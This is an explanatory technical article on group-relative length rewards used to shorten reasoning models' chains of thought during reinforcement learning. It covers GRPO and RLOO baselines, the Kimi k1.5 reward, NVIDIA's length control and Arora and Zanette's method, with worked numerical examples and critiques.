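# Length rewards that compare a model's answers to the same prompt

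## Why a response's length is scored against other responses to the same prompt

A length reward is the part of a language model's training signal that depends on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its response. Developers use it mainly on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. They train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring rule rates them, and an algorithm makes the better-rated ones more likely. This training has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming, but it has also lengthened their chains of thought, and every extra token takes time and computing power. The simplest remedies set a token limit or a fixed penalty per token. Since January 2025, a family of methods has instead sampled several responses to each prompt and scored each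 one's length relative to the others.

### Training on answers that a program can check

For many problems, a program can check a response by comparing its final number with a known solution or by running its code against tests. The reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of what the model wrote before the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, adding only a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the proper tags. Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The responses sampled for one prompt in one step form a group.

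A reward of 1 means little on its own, since nearly every response to an easy question gets it. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the model usually scores on that prompt, from the reward to get the response's advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

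One baseline for a response is the mean reward of the other responses in its group. This is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019 and which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models. For k responses with rewards r₁ to rₖ, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

Take a group of four responses, three correct and one wrong:

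- each correct response: 1 − (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33
- the wrong response: 0 − (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = −1

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the baseline does not bias the direction of the update because it leaves out the response being scored.

DeepSeek-AI used a different formula, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the mean of the whole group and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

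Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all k rewards) / (standard deviation of all k rewards)

In the same group of four, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433:

- each correct response: (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = 0.58
- the wrong response: (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73

Before the division, the two formulas differ only by a constant factor of k/(k − 1), here 4/3. The division matters more because it rescales every group's rewards to the same spread, which can considerably change the strength of a length reward.

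When rewards depend only on correctness and a group has both right and wrong answers, every correct response gets a positive advantage and every wrong one gets a negative advantage. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) calls this property crucial. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Adding a length reward creates differences within an all-correct group and can give a correct response a negative advantage.

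### Why responses lengthen

A correctness reward does not depend on how many tokens a response uses. If checking a step or trying a second method raises the chance of a right answer even slightly, training favours it. During DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its average response grew steadily longer. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped, so at least some of the added length improved accuracy.

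Wrong responses may run long partly because of an accident in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A common version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its own number of tokens, so a wrong response of 10,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as strongly per token as one of 1,000 tokens. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) credits this explanation to the 2025 work on Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that wrong responses were considerably longer than correct ones when training used this division. That result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard problems lead to both longer responses and more mistakes anyway.

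Researchers use the word "overthinking" in two senses. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) uses it for the growth in response length during reinforcement learning, while granting that this growth improved performance. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a narrower and more useful sense, for computation on simple problems that brings minimal benefit. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer. One response, from QwQ-32B-Preview, gave 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first solution reached the right answer in 39.

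The pattern held on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained the right answer, its first solution was right more than 92% of the time. QwQ-32B-Preview also gave more solutions on easy problems than on hard ones, averaging 3.7 at the two easiest levels of MATH500 (500 competition problems graded by difficulty) and 3.0 at the two hardest. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, because each attempt at a hard problem is longer. Most of the repetition is therefore on easy problems, which need less length than hard ones.

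Beyond some point, extra length goes with lower accuracy. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses to each question from two small models and ranked them by length. For one of the models, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was highest among the second-shortest responses on the MATH benchmark and among the fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In every combination of model and benchmark, the shortest response was correct for more than 60% of questions. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied the token budget from 500 to 16,000 and found that two 32-billion-parameter models were most accurate on AIME problems at about 12,000. Some length can be removed, but a rule that simply favours the shortest response would sometimes favour one that stopped too early.

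### What a fixed penalty does to difficult problems

The length a correct answer needs depends heavily on the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that both reasoning and non-reasoning models write more on harder problems in every dataset it covered. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), which used eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems, correct answers ran to about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones.

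The link between difficulty and length weakens for the hardest problems. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the average length of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts at very hard mathematics problems fell from 79,100 tokens at the easiest of four levels to 54,800 at the hardest. But models rarely solve problems of that kind, and a group with no correct response provides no correctness signal. The problems that drive training are those a model solves some of the time, and among these, harder problems usually do get longer responses.

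Suppose a developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. At the average lengths in *Halt Vector*, a correct answer loses 0.23 on an easy problem and 0.74 on a hard one. The baseline comes from the same prompt, so it cancels the penalty that all the responses share. But lengths vary by more tokens on hard problems, and the baseline doesn't remove the resulting differences in penalty.

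An easy prompt might have two correct responses, of 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, and a hard prompt might have two, of 6,000 and 12,000. In each pair, the longer response is twice as long as the shorter one. Under the fixed penalty, the easy pair scores 0.85 and 0.70, a gap of 0.15, while the hard pair scores 0.40 and −0.20, a gap of 0.60. The pressure to be brief is therefore four times as strong on the prompt that needs more tokens. Worse, a wrong 1,000-token guess on the hard prompt scores −0.10, which is higher than the score of the correct 12,000-token response.

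Other fixed rules have related faults. One alternative multiplies the reward by a constant slightly below 1 for every token, which Kassenaar and colleagues call "non-adaptive" because it presses easy and hard questions to be equally brief. Another sets a hard limit. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared two such limits with ordinary GRPO after 800 training steps:

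| Training | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |

On the easier benchmark, the limits removed half to three quarters of the tokens and barely lowered the score, but on AIME they lowered it by 6.2 and 8.5 points.

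A single limit can also fail to provide a training signal. If the limit is 5,000 tokens, every response to a problem that takes 2,000 falls under it, and every response to one that takes 7,000 exceeds it. Either way, all correct responses to the problem get the same reward, which leaves no differences for training to use. *The Halt Vector* estimates that one global limit would leave about 52% of its problems without a usable signal.

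### Comparison within the group

Scoring length against the group removes the dependence on absolute token counts. In both imaginary pairs, the shorter response is at the bottom of the range and the longer at the top, and their lengths are 0.67 and 1.33 times the pair's mean. A length reward based on either measure therefore separates the short and long responses by the same amount in the easy pair as in the hard pair. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, say they normalise lengths for each prompt so that long reasoning on hard problems is not penalised disproportionately. Measures with fixed ends, such as a response's position between the shortest and longest, also let the developer know the largest possible penalty in advance and keep it smaller than the reward for being correct.

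Comparing responses to the same prompt also lets the length standard change with the model. Li and colleagues point out that the best length shifts during training, so a fixed standard becomes outdated, whereas a group sampled from the current model reflects how long its responses are now. However, some response in a group is always the longest, even when all of them are already concise, so the comparison cannot show when the model has become brief enough.

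Penalising length equally on every prompt may also be a mistake. *SmartThinker* (2026) argues that a constant weight on length, even when combined with group statistics, can give a correct but long response a negative advantage, so that training treats it much like a wrong one. Several methods respond by using the group's solve rate as a measure of difficulty. *PACE* (2026) scales a group-relative penalty by that rate, so that the penalty shrinks on problems the model seldom solves. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does the same with a penalty that begins shortly before a fixed maximum length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) instead assumes no fixed relation between difficulty and length. Its reward encourages longer reasoning on a question when the sampled responses suggest that length improves accuracy, and penalises it when concise responses suffice.

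The advantage of judging each problem separately does not always hold up in training. After its offline estimate, *The Halt Vector* trained models both ways and tested them on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. A plain global penalty cut reasoning tokens by 5.9% and lowered accuracy from 0.813 to 0.803. The best of the per-problem budgets cut tokens by 4.5% and raised accuracy to 0.830, but another cut them by only 0.3% and lowered accuracy to 0.792. These effects are small, and a token budget for each problem is not quite the same as a comparison among responses, but they suggest that a signal that looks better offline may not produce shorter answers.

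### The choices that separate the methods

Most of the methods add a length term to the correctness reward:

total reward = correctness + penalty weight × length term

A few papers multiply the correctness and length terms instead of adding them. The penalty weight, which papers denote by different letters, sets how much length counts relative to correctness. The length term itself depends on five other decisions.

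- The comparison set is the set of responses whose lengths supply the standard. It may be the whole group, only its correct members, or samples from a frozen earlier copy of the model.
- The scale turns a token count into a score. Min–max normalisation, which the Kimi Team used, places a length between the shortest and longest in the comparison set. A z-score subtracts the mean length and divides by the standard deviation of lengths. Other methods divide by an average length, or count the difference in tokens directly.
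- The anchor is the single length from which a reward measures distance, for instance the mean of the comparison set or its shortest correct response.
- The correctness gate, where a method has one, restricts the length reward to correct responses. Without a gate, a wrong response can gain by being short.
- The schedule fixes when in training the length reward applies: from the first step, after a period of ordinary training, or only while accuracy holds up.

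These decisions interact, and a small invented group makes the effects easier to follow. Six responses to one prompt serve as the running example:

| Response | Tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | wrong |
| B | 2,000 | correct |
| C | 3,000 | correct |
| D | 4,000 | correct |
| E | 7,000 | correct |
| F | 9,000 | wrong |

The group matches the pattern Su and colleagues observed, in which accuracy is highest at moderate lengths. Response A stopped too soon, and F ran on without reaching the answer. Both are wrong, so the range of lengths depends on which responses are compared. It is 1,000 to 9,000 tokens across the whole group, but 2,000 to 7,000 among the correct responses. Response E is hard to judge because it is correct but took more than three times as many tokens as B, and nothing in the group shows whether the extra 5,000 were repetition or a slower route that the model needed.

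## Kimi k1.5: position between the shortest and longest response

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi k1.5 model partly with a length reward that depends on where a response falls between the shortest and longest responses to the same prompt. The Kimi Team introduced the reward to slow the growth in response length during reinforcement learning, partly because people often dislike overlong reasoning. The comparison includes wrong answers.

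### The formula

*Kimi k1.5* defines the reward in two steps. Each response i first gets a score based on its length:

λᵢ = 0.5 − (lengthᵢ − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

The length reward then depends on whether the answer is right:

- correct answer: λᵢ
- wrong answer: λᵢ or 0, whichever is lower

If all the responses have the same length, the fraction would divide by zero, and every response gets a length reward of 0.

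The fraction is the min–max position, which is 0 for the shortest response and 1 for the longest. Subtracting it from 0.5 gives a score between +0.5 and −0.5, with zero at the midpoint between the two extremes. The Kimi Team adds the length reward to the correctness reward and gives the penalty weight no letter, so call it w. (In several later papers λ is the penalty weight, but here it is the length score.)

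In the running example the range is 8,000 tokens and the midpoint is 5,000:

| Response | Tokens | Answer | Position | λ | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2,000 | correct | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 4,000 | correct | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| E | 7,000 | correct | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| F | 9,000 | wrong | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

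Response A is the shortest and would have earned the full 0.5 bonus if it had been correct, but the cap on wrong answers removes that bonus. B, C and D are correct and shorter than the midpoint, so they earn a bonus, which shrinks by 0.125 for each extra 1,000 tokens. E is also correct but is 2,000 tokens past the midpoint, so it loses 0.25. F is wrong, so it gets no reward for correctness, and it also receives the largest possible length penalty.

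The two wrong answers, A and F, earn no bonus, but their lengths set both ends of the scale. If only the correct responses set it, B would score 0.5 and E would score −0.5, a gap of 1. Including A and F narrows the gap to 0.625, which weakens the incentive to be brief. A short wrong answer also lowers the scores of the correct responses. Without A, the shortest length would be 2,000 tokens and B would earn 0.5 instead of 0.375.

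### From reward to advantage

The Kimi Team's training algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation. It also adds a term that keeps the updated model close to the one that produced the responses. In the running example the six length rewards happen to add up to zero, so the mean total reward is 0.67 at any penalty weight. The advantages are:

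| Response | Answer | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| B | correct | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| C | correct | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| D | correct | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| E | correct | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| F | wrong | −0.67 | −0.77 | −1.17 |

At a weight of 0.2, training still encourages E about two thirds as strongly as B. At a weight of 1, it barely encourages E, and above 1.33 it discourages E even though E's answer is right.

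That threshold is lower on easier prompts. Before any length reward, a correct response's advantage equals the share of the group that is wrong, which is 0.33 here but only 0.06 when 15 of 16 responses are correct. If the longest response in that easier group is correct, a weight of 0.2 lowers its reward by 0.1, which makes its advantage negative, assuming the group's length rewards average about zero.

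In a group with no wrong answers, training discourages every response longer than the group's mean length, however small the weight. The 0.5 in the formula has no effect there, because it raises every reward equally and the baseline subtracts it. It matters only when some answers are wrong, because it determines where the cap begins to apply.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

Under the Kimi reward, a group with no correct answer still produces a training signal. Take four wrong responses of 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens:

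| Tokens | λ | Length reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.125w |
| 3,000 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.125w |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | +0.125w |
| 9,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375w |

Training makes three failed attempts more likely only because they are shorter than the fourth. The cap stops the 1,000-token response from gaining more than the 5,000-token one, but length is still the only signal, because penalizing one response lowers the baseline against which the others are measured.

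This pressure applies to the problems the model finds hardest, on which a longer attempt might eventually succeed. The Kimi Team sampled each problem in proportion to its failure rate, which probably made such groups more common, since problems the model had never solved came up most often. The team also observed that response length grew fastest on the harder benchmarks, which suggests the model was learning to use extra tokens on hard problems.

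Dropping such groups before the update avoids the problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, keeps only groups whose average reward is above 0 and at most 0.8. This excludes groups with no correct answer and groups in which nearly every answer is right, where length would otherwise supply most of the signal. The stated reason is that both kinds of group provide little or no correctness signal, but the filter also limits how often a length penalty acts alone.

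### A response that runs to the token limit

The scale depends entirely on two responses, so one very long response can change everyone else's score. Kimi k1.5 trained with a context of 128,000 tokens (131,072 in exact terms), which leaves plenty of room for this to happen. Suppose response F got stuck and stopped only at 129,000 tokens:

| Response | Length reward, F at 9,000 tokens | Length reward, F at 129,000 tokens |
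|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.492 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.484 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.477 |
| E | −0.25 | 0.453 |
| F (wrong) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The range is now 16 times as wide, which shrinks the reward gap between B and E from 0.625 to 0.039. The midpoint moves to 65,000 tokens, so E gets a bonus for brevity. Training still discourages F, which is reasonable because F wasted the most tokens, but it barely favors B over E.

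Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, raise this objection to linear scales and propose a different one. They take the z-score of each length and pass it through the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off at −1 and 1:

score = tanh(−0.5 × z-score)

They keep the Kimi rule that a wrong answer cannot earn a positive length reward. They argue that the curve prevents an extreme response from erasing the differences among the others, but the running example does not support this. With F at 9,000 tokens, B scores 0.393 and E scores −0.442, a gap of 0.835. With F at 129,000, the scores are 0.234 and 0.183, a gap of 0.051. The gap again falls to about a sixteenth, because one extreme length inflates the standard deviation much as it widens the range. The curve limits the extreme response's own score but does little to preserve the differences among the others. Ranking the responses by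 length would preserve them, since a rank does not depend on how far away the longest response is.

Other parts of the Kimi system probably made the problem less common. Its software stops a response early when it detects repeated text during sampling, and the developers can give such responses an extra penalty. A model stuck in a loop would seldom reach the limit, although one that kept trying new approaches still could.

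In the opposite case, which is more common, all the lengths are close together. The longest response still scores a full point less than the shortest if both are correct, even if they differ by only a few tokens.

### A warmup in two stages

In preliminary experiments, the Kimi Team found that the length penalty could slow the early part of training. Training in *Kimi k1.5* therefore starts without the penalty, then applies it with a constant weight until the end. The team describes this as a way to "gradually warm up" the penalty, although the weight rises in a single step rather than slowly, as in a usual warmup. The team does not state when the switch happens.

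One likely reason for the early slowdown is that a model solves fewer problems at the start. More groups then contain no correct answer, and in those groups the length reward favours shorter wrong answers. The model may also need longer attempts to discover checking and backtracking, and the penalty would discourage those attempts before the model had learned to benefit from them. In some later experiments, applying a length reward from the start made training collapse.

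Jiang and colleagues offer some separate evidence for delaying the length reward. The first stage of their training rewards correct responses in which the model's uncertainty about the next token drops sharply during the reasoning. The second stage replaces that reward with the length reward. Average accuracy was 68.4% with the stages in sequence and 62.6% with both rewards from the beginning.

They also compared the directions in which the length reward and the reward for reduced uncertainty would change the model, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. It was −0.45 before training and −0.05 after the first stage, so the two rewards conflicted considerably at first and very little later. This supports adding the length reward late, but the Kimi Team did not use a reward for reduced uncertainty, and the result is weaker evidence about a length reward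 combined with correctness alone.

### The long2short phase

The Kimi Team used the same formula again to produce a version of the model that reasons briefly. It calls this task "long2short" and compared four approaches:

- Model merging averages the weights of a long-reasoning model and a shorter-answering one, with no further training.
- Shortest rejection sampling draws eight responses to each question and fine-tunes the model on the shortest correct one.
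- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The better one is the shortest correct response. The worse ones are longer responses that are either wrong, or correct but 1.5 times as long.
- Long2short reinforcement learning starts from a model that balances accuracy and length well after ordinary training. It then applies the length reward in a separate phase, with a much lower limit on response length.

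The reduced maximum length penalises responses that exceed the desired length, even if they might have turned out correct. This phase therefore combines a relative reward with a fixed limit. The limit also bounds the range of lengths, so a very long response distorts the scale less than it would in the main training.

The reinforcement learning version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, and used an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The Kimi Team reports that it used tokens more efficiently than the alternatives. The evidence is a scatter plot of accuracy against length, without a table of the other methods' scores. The plot includes shortest rejection sampling only in combination with model merging, not by itself. Another model from the same work, whose responses were shortened further, scored 88.2% on MATH500.

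The published scores of the long and short models give some idea of the cost:

| Benchmark | Kimi k1.5, long reasoning | Kimi k1.5, short reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.5 | 60.8 | −16.7 |
| MATH500 | 96.2 | 94.6 | −1.6 |

Accuracy fell ten times as many points on the hard contest as on the easier benchmark. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with fixed token limits, and the limit in the long2short phase may partly explain this one. The team chose the starting model for its balance of accuracy and length, and the short model also drew on other training techniques, so the comparison is not a strict before and after. Still, the short model did much better on AIME 2024 than conventional models of the time, such as DeepSeek V3 (39.2%) and GPT-4o (9.3%).

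### The missing penalty weight

The Kimi Team multiplies the length reward by a weighting parameter, w, but does not publish its value, which makes the method hard to reproduce or judge. If w is below 2, a correct response always earns more than a wrong one from the same group, because a correct response earns at least 1 − 0.5w and a wrong one earns at most 0.

That guarantee doesn't fully protect accuracy, because a model learns ways of answering, each with some chance of being right. Suppose a thorough approach is right 90% of the time and produces the longest response in the group, while a hasty approach produces the shortest and is right with probability p. Their expected rewards are:

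- thorough: 0.9 − 0.5w
- hasty: p × (1 + 0.5w)

At a weight of 0.2, the hasty approach earns more if it is right over 73% of the time. At a weight of 1, it needs to be right only 27% of the time. The bonus for haste disappears once the model answers hastily every time, because the whole range of lengths moves down and the average response gains nothing from being short, but the model remains less accurate.

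*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) warns of this kind of exploitation, arguing that rewards based on group comparisons encourage overly brief responses, especially on simple questions. In one of the paper's training runs, accuracy on the training problems fell at first while the total reward rose. That run used Arora and Zanette's reward to represent group-based designs, so it does not show how often the Kimi reward has the same effect.

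The Kimi Team's own experiments do not settle the matter either. Its ablation studies, which change one part of a system to measure its effect, cover three subjects:

- the trade-off between model size and response length
- the benefit of discouraging poor responses instead of only imitating good ones
- the order in which the model sees easy and hard problems

None of these results compares training with and without the length reward. The long2short results come closest, but they combine the reward with a lower maximum response length and a carefully chosen starting model. How much the length reward contributed to Kimi k1.5's accuracy or brevity is unknown.

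### Adoption by other developers

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the open model of that name, adopts min–max normalisation and calls it Group Relative Length Control. NVIDIA used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on human preferences scores responses that no program can check. NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them in pairs, giving each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5.

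During this training, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, even though the reward model was given only the final answers. NVIDIA considered much of it redundant, since the prompts rarely needed extensive reasoning.

The length term is 1 minus the response's min–max position, minus the group's mean of that value. NVIDIA calculates it separately for the reasoning and the final answer, multiplies each by 0.5 and adds both to the helpfulness score. Subtracting the mean keeps the average reward unchanged but doesn't affect the advantages, because the baseline would remove it anyway. The term therefore has the same effect on the advantages as the Kimi formula without the cap on wrong answers. If the six lengths in the running example were reasoning lengths, response A would gain 0.21, the most in its group, but it gains nothing under the Kimi reward.

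A separate bonus partly replaces the missing cap. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its helpfulness score is at or above the 80th percentile of its group, and the same rule applies to the shortest final answer. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

When responses aren't simply right or wrong, even a modest length term can reverse their ranking by quality. Suppose two responses have helpfulness scores of 3.2 and 3.0, and the better one has the longer reasoning. Ignoring the final answers and the bonuses, NVIDIA's term changes their rewards to 2.95 and 3.25, so training favours the worse response. In the Kimi setting, a correct answer starts a full point ahead of a wrong one, so their order is much harder to reverse.

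In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's method on two other models. They trained the models on 13,000 open-ended prompts and measured instruction following, difficult dialogue and creative writing. They also tested their own method, QGLAS, which first calculates advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus to the shorter responses with positive advantages, so the bonus cannot reverse the sign of an advantage.

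| Model | Training | Average score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 20.46 | 3,792 |
| Qwen3-4B | quality reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 |
| Qwen3-4B | NVIDIA's length control | 29.14 | 2,877 |
| Qwen3-4B | QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | none | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | quality reward only | 60.30 | 7,199 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | NVIDIA's length control | 54.80 | 4,935 |
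| GLM-4.7-Flash | QGLAS | 60.03 | 4,904 |

When NVIDIA's method cut length by a little over 30%, it kept 74.9% of the improvement from quality training on Qwen3-4B and 68.3% on GLM-4.7-Flash. Weng and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and they used a different reward model from NVIDIA's. But they tried a range of penalty weights on Qwen3-4B, and NVIDIA's method lost some of the improvement at every one. The result doesn't necessarily contradict NVIDIA's claim, which was about accuracy, because these tests also measured qualities such as good creative writing. It does suggest that a min–max term is riskier when the main reward is a graded score.

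*Rufus-Air* describes its length penalty as "related to but not the same as" the Kimi reward. The penalty is zero up to the length of the shortest correct response, then rises linearly to a maximum at the token limit. Because the limit fixes the upper end of the scale, one very long response cannot change the penalties of the others. The training stage with this penalty raised accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%, but lowered it by 2.6 to 2.8 points on the 2025 and 2026 AIME. The stage changed several things at once, so the penalty may not have caused the drop on AIME.

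NVIDIA has continued to control length in later models but has published fewer details. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes its training from human feedback as similar to that of the Nano model but does not explain the length control. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions a small penalty on reasoning length in training a chat model that the main model then learned to imitate. For a video model in the same project, NVIDIA used fixed thresholds instead. A correct response keeps its full reward up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, after which the reward falls gradually to 95% at 4,096 tokens.

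Two reports from November 2026 also describe changing length penalties during training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes adding a small group-relative length term late in one training run, a delay like the Kimi Team's. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), NVIDIA applied group-relative penalties to the reasoning and the answer of a small conversational model, as it had for Nano. It found that strengthening and relaxing the penalties in cycles helped improve accuracy while keeping responses shorter. The cycles also switched a rule about responses that exceed the token limit on and off, so the penalties may not explain the whole effect. Still, the finding is a reason to test alternatives to the constant penalty that the Kimi Team used after its warmup.

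## Arora and Zanette: distance from the average correct response

In February 2025, a few weeks after the Kimi report, Arora and Zanette of Carnegie Mellon University published a length reward that compares correct responses only with one another. Wrong answers receive no reward, whatever their length, and don't affect how correct ones are scored. Unlike the Kimi Team, they reported their penalty weights and the accuracy at each. They also offered a proof that the reward preserves accuracy.

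### The objective

The reward multiplies correctness by a discount for length:

- correct answer: 1 − α × σ(z)
- wrong answer: 0

The penalty weight α is at least 0 and less than 1, and z is the z-score of the response's length among the correct responses to the same prompt:

z = (length − mean length of correct responses) / (standard deviation of those lengths)

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct response of average length has a z-score of 0, so its reward falls by α/2. The reduction is close to 0 for a very short correct response and close to α for a very long one.

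In the running example the four correct responses have a mean length of 4,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,871. At a weight of 0.2, with advantages from RLOO, the results are:

| Response | Tokens | Answer | z | σ(z) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | wrong | – | – | 0 | −0.72 |
| B | 2,000 | correct | −1.07 | 0.256 | 0.949 | 0.42 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | −0.53 | 0.369 | 0.926 | 0.39 |
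| D | 4,000 | correct | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.36 |
| E | 7,000 | correct | 1.60 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.28 |
| F | 9,000 | wrong | – | – | 0 | −0.72 |

Training encourages E about two thirds as strongly as B, much as it does under the Kimi reward at the same weight. If F gets stuck and runs to 129,000 tokens, the gap between B and E nearly disappears under the Kimi reward, but here nothing changes because F is wrong. An extremely long correct response would still shrink the gaps between other responses. If E had taken 127,000 tokens, the gap in reward between B and D would fall from 0.049 to 0.002. That should happen less often, since a response stuck in a loop seldom reaches the right answer.

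This reward also puts less pressure on responses to be short when the problem is hard. If every response is wrong, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect on training, whereas the Kimi reward would still favour the shorter wrong responses. If only one response is correct, its length doesn't affect its reward, because there is no other correct response to compare it with.

But when only two responses are correct, their z-scores are always −1 and 1, no matter how close their lengths are. Responses of 4,000 and 4,010 tokens therefore differ in reward by 0.46α, the same as responses of 4,000 and 12,000 tokens. Min–max normalisation has the same weakness.

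### Why a correct answer always beats a wrong one

The sigmoid never reaches 1, so a correct answer always earns more than 1 − α, which is above 0 because α is below 1. With α = 0.2, even the longest correct response earns more than 0.8. RLOO advantages have the same order as the rewards, so every correct response in a group also has a higher advantage than every wrong one.

One response's advantage can be higher than another's and still be negative. *DRPO*, a later paper on the same problem, argues that models lose accuracy when developers add length rewards to GRPO because long correct responses get negative advantages. In the running example, E's advantage stays positive up to a weight of 0.66. In a group of eight with seven correct answers, the advantage of a correct response two standard deviations above the mean length falls below zero at a weight of about 0.28.

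As with the Kimi reward, the guarantee doesn't stop a hasty approach from earning more than a thorough one. Suppose again that the thorough approach is right 90% of the time and the hasty one with probability p, and that their correct responses lie one standard deviation above and below the mean length. Their expected rewards are:

- thorough: 0.9 × (1 − 0.73α)
- hasty: p × (1 − 0.27α)

At a weight of 0.2, the hasty approach earns more if it is right over 81% of the time, and at 0.4 that threshold drops to 71%.

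### The proof that accuracy is preserved

Arora and Zanette prove two results about the policy that maximises their objective, where a policy is the model's set of probabilities for each possible response. The policy is as accurate as one that maximises correctness alone, and its average length is no greater than that of any correct response to the same prompt. The proof makes two explicit assumptions:

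- The policy is tabular, meaning that training can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately, as if filling in a table.
- Coverage holds, meaning that every prompt has at least one correct response that the model could give.

The policy that maximizes expected reward always answers correctly. Wrong responses earn 0, while any correct response earns more than 1 − α. If a policy sometimes answered incorrectly, moving the probability of its wrong responses to correct ones would raise its expected reward.

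For the part of the proof about length, Arora and Zanette suppose that the best policy's average length exceeds the length of some correct response. They replace the policy with one that always gives that response, and infer from its shorter length that the average penalty must fall.

That inference can fail because the sigmoid flattens out. A policy that splits evenly between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens averages 5,500. If the curve has already levelled off by 5,000 tokens, always writing 5,000 would raise the average penalty even though it lowers the average length. The result still holds under the assumptions if the replacement is the shortest correct response, since no correct response has a smaller penalty.

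The tabular assumption is the hardest to accept. With a table, the policy can always give a short response that happens to be right, so shortening its responses doesn't reduce accuracy. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and on a new problem it has only general tendencies, such as whether to check its work. The proof therefore leaves out the choice between a hasty and a thorough approach. The accuracy preserved in the proof is also 100%, while the larger of the two models in the experiments solved 56% of AIME problems before this training.

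Coverage is a milder assumption. If the model never finds a correct response to a prompt, all rewards for that prompt are 0, so the length reward neither helps nor hurts.

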